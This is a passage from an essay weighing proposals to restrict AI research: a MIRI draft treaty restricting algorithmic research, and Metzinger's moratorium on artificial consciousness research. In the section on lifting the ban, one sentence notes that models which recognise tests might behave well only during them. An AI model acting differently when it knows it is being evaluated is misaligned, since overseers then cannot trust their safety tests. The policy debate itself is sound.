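Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but point to precedents for it. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Nobody knows whether this is constitutional, because when the government took a publication to court in 1979 over its plan to describe the hydrogen bomb, it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A less encouraging precedent they cite is the arms-export rules that, until 1996, held back private companies' use of cryptography, on which everyone's security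 now depends.

The best reply from supporters of a ban is that if research stayed unrestricted, governments would eventually have to inspect home computers to enforce the limits on training, which would be worse than restricting research. This argument has some force for a complete recipe that anyone with a few chips could follow, since such a recipe is more like a working cyberattack than a general article. It has much less force for a mathematical paper that would become dangerous only after several further discoveries, though Article VIII could cover both.

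### Who decides what counts

The boundary depends on words such as "materially" and "significantly", which scientists could interpret very differently. When researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, they tested it mainly on translation, so a committee might have classed their work as a permitted application. The transformer turned out to be the most important advance in general-purpose AI for years.

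Scientists could ask the international body for a ruling, as companies ask regulators, and Scher suggests that they register their plans in advance for a quick automated review. But he leaves open what research to restrict, and acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. If a mistake could mean prison, careful scientists would avoid even permitted research that resembles banned research, as some of the researchers Kempner surveyed did after a much milder threat. A ban could also hinder safety research, because an explanation of how models learn may also show how to train them more cheaply.

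The body would have a lot of power over science. Its director could move the boundary of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Other countries could send representatives but would have no veto. Researchers could ask the body to change a boundary, but only governments could take a dispute further. Scher warns that governments could misuse the verification methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

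Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people at a private company in control of superintelligence. That is a good reason to accept some international control, but not a reason to deny scientists the right to appeal to an independent court. Allowing such appeals would not make superintelligence easier to build.

### Research in secret

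A ban could drive research underground, where nobody would check its safety. According to a study that Scher cites, developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to create about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. The draft would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored.

*Why a research ban?* estimates that making it illegal to publish new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. Scher expects total effort to fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a gain that now takes one year would take 10 to 100 years. At the upper end of Scher's range, 30 years of secret research would still produce three years of ordinary progress, enough to make training 27 times as efficient.

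Secret researchers would have trouble testing their ideas at scale, because many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones and inspectors would watch the large clusters. This is the strongest reply to the objection, but it becomes weaker if AI systems can do the research themselves, since a secret project would then need computers but no human experts. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem for verification. People who broke the ban would also tend to be the least worried about the danger, so the unilateralist's curse would apply to any remaining research.

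### Knowing when to lift the ban

The draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting its restrictions, including years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that its methods will work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They would also want any further development to happen in a cautious, internationally monitored project.

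The ban would keep researchers from gathering the most direct evidence that these conditions had been met. A method might control every legal model but fail on a much more capable one, and nobody could find out without building that model. Mill's worry about fallibility is especially serious here, because the experiment that could prove the ban unnecessary might also kill everyone. Biologists in the 1970s had an easier task because they could test recombinant DNA on mice.

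Officials would also have a strong incentive to keep the ban, because lifting it too early might cause a catastrophe, while nobody could identify the patients whom superintelligence would have saved if they kept it too long. Lifting it would require both the American and Chinese governments to agree, so either could block the decision. Either could also withdraw, but only after giving a year's notice and surrendering its large AI clusters.

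Researchers could still collect some evidence safely. They could study legal models and develop theories that predict how stronger ones will behave. The draft allows exceptions to its training limits for safety evaluations, so the two governments could also raise the limit gradually. Tripling it seven times would raise it more than a thousandfold. Researchers would publish their predictions before each increase, and the governments would stop if the predictions failed. This approach assumes that danger grows gradually enough for people to notice. Models that recognise tests might also behave well only during them.

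An expiry date would force governments to reconsider the evidence, but it could also restart the race if they failed to agree on a renewal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of building superintelligence themselves. The ban might then end because it was failing, even if nobody had learned to make superintelligence safe.

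### Metzinger's moratorium

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He wants to protect the AI systems themselves. Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, reconstructs the argument: nobody has a good theory of consciousness or suffering, so nobody can calculate the risk that machines will suffer on a vast scale, and taking an incalculable risk of that size is unethical.

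Metzinger thinks a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, can be in negative states, and cannot recognise the self-model as a model. If it could recognise this, it would not experience the negative states as its own. If a system met all four conditions, developers could multiply its suffering by copying it.

Metzinger's argument would apply even if AI posed no danger to people. It also has a close precedent in research ethics, because an experiment that creates a suffering subject harms someone who never agreed to take part. But unlike the extinction argument, it starts from the lack of any estimated probability of harm.

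Krzanowski objects that Metzinger makes a category mistake by giving imaginary machines the properties of living creatures. This objection seems weak, because Metzinger needs only the possibility that machines could suffer, and engineers routinely consider how a bridge might fail before anyone has built it. Krzanowski has a stronger point in asking for evidence, since being unable to calculate a risk does not make it large. Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, partly answers this by citing an argument that the chance of some AI systems being conscious by 2030 is much higher than 0.1%, and that people should take risks of that size into account. But taking a risk into account requires much less than banning the research.

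The estimate also means that the moratorium could cover much of AI capability research, because a developer who accepts the estimate knowingly risks creating consciousness with each advanced model. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have proposed a similar rule, which *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) calls the Avoidance Strategy. Under this rule, developers may build an AI only if they are certain that it will not be conscious. One advantage is that nobody has to determine whether a system is conscious, but few developers of advanced AI could honestly claim to be certain.

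Wolfson (2026), in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*, considers it impractical to avoid creating conscious AI, because consciousness might emerge unintentionally and companies under competitive pressure will not all hold back. He proposes protections that increase when a system shows signs such as distress or preferences. These signs are hard to interpret in language models, which learn from human writing how people express distress. Metzinger now thinks the most immediate risk is that many people will wrongly believe AI is conscious, and suggests forbidding language models to call themselves "I".

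*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) argues that not doing the research would not prevent bad outcomes, since well-chosen studies can help developers avoid making systems that suffer. This is a good argument against a ban on studying consciousness in AI, but not against a ban on deliberately building a system that might suffer, because researchers can learn a lot from human brains and existing models without building one.

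Unlike the MIRI draft, Metzinger's moratorium has an end date, 2050, but researchers might not understand consciousness by then. He intended them to gradually replace the general ban with narrower rules based on evidence. That could work only if the ban left them enough freedom to collect the evidence.

Another response is to design AI that cannot suffer. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a machine could have the useful functions of pain without the suffering. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes that the whole field agree to build AI designed not to be conscious. Capability research could then continue without creating AI that suffers. But developers would need to know which designs prevent consciousness, and Metzinger's argument begins from the fact that nobody has a theory for identifying them. An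 AI that feels nothing could still cause human extinction, so MIRI's case for a ban would be unaffected.
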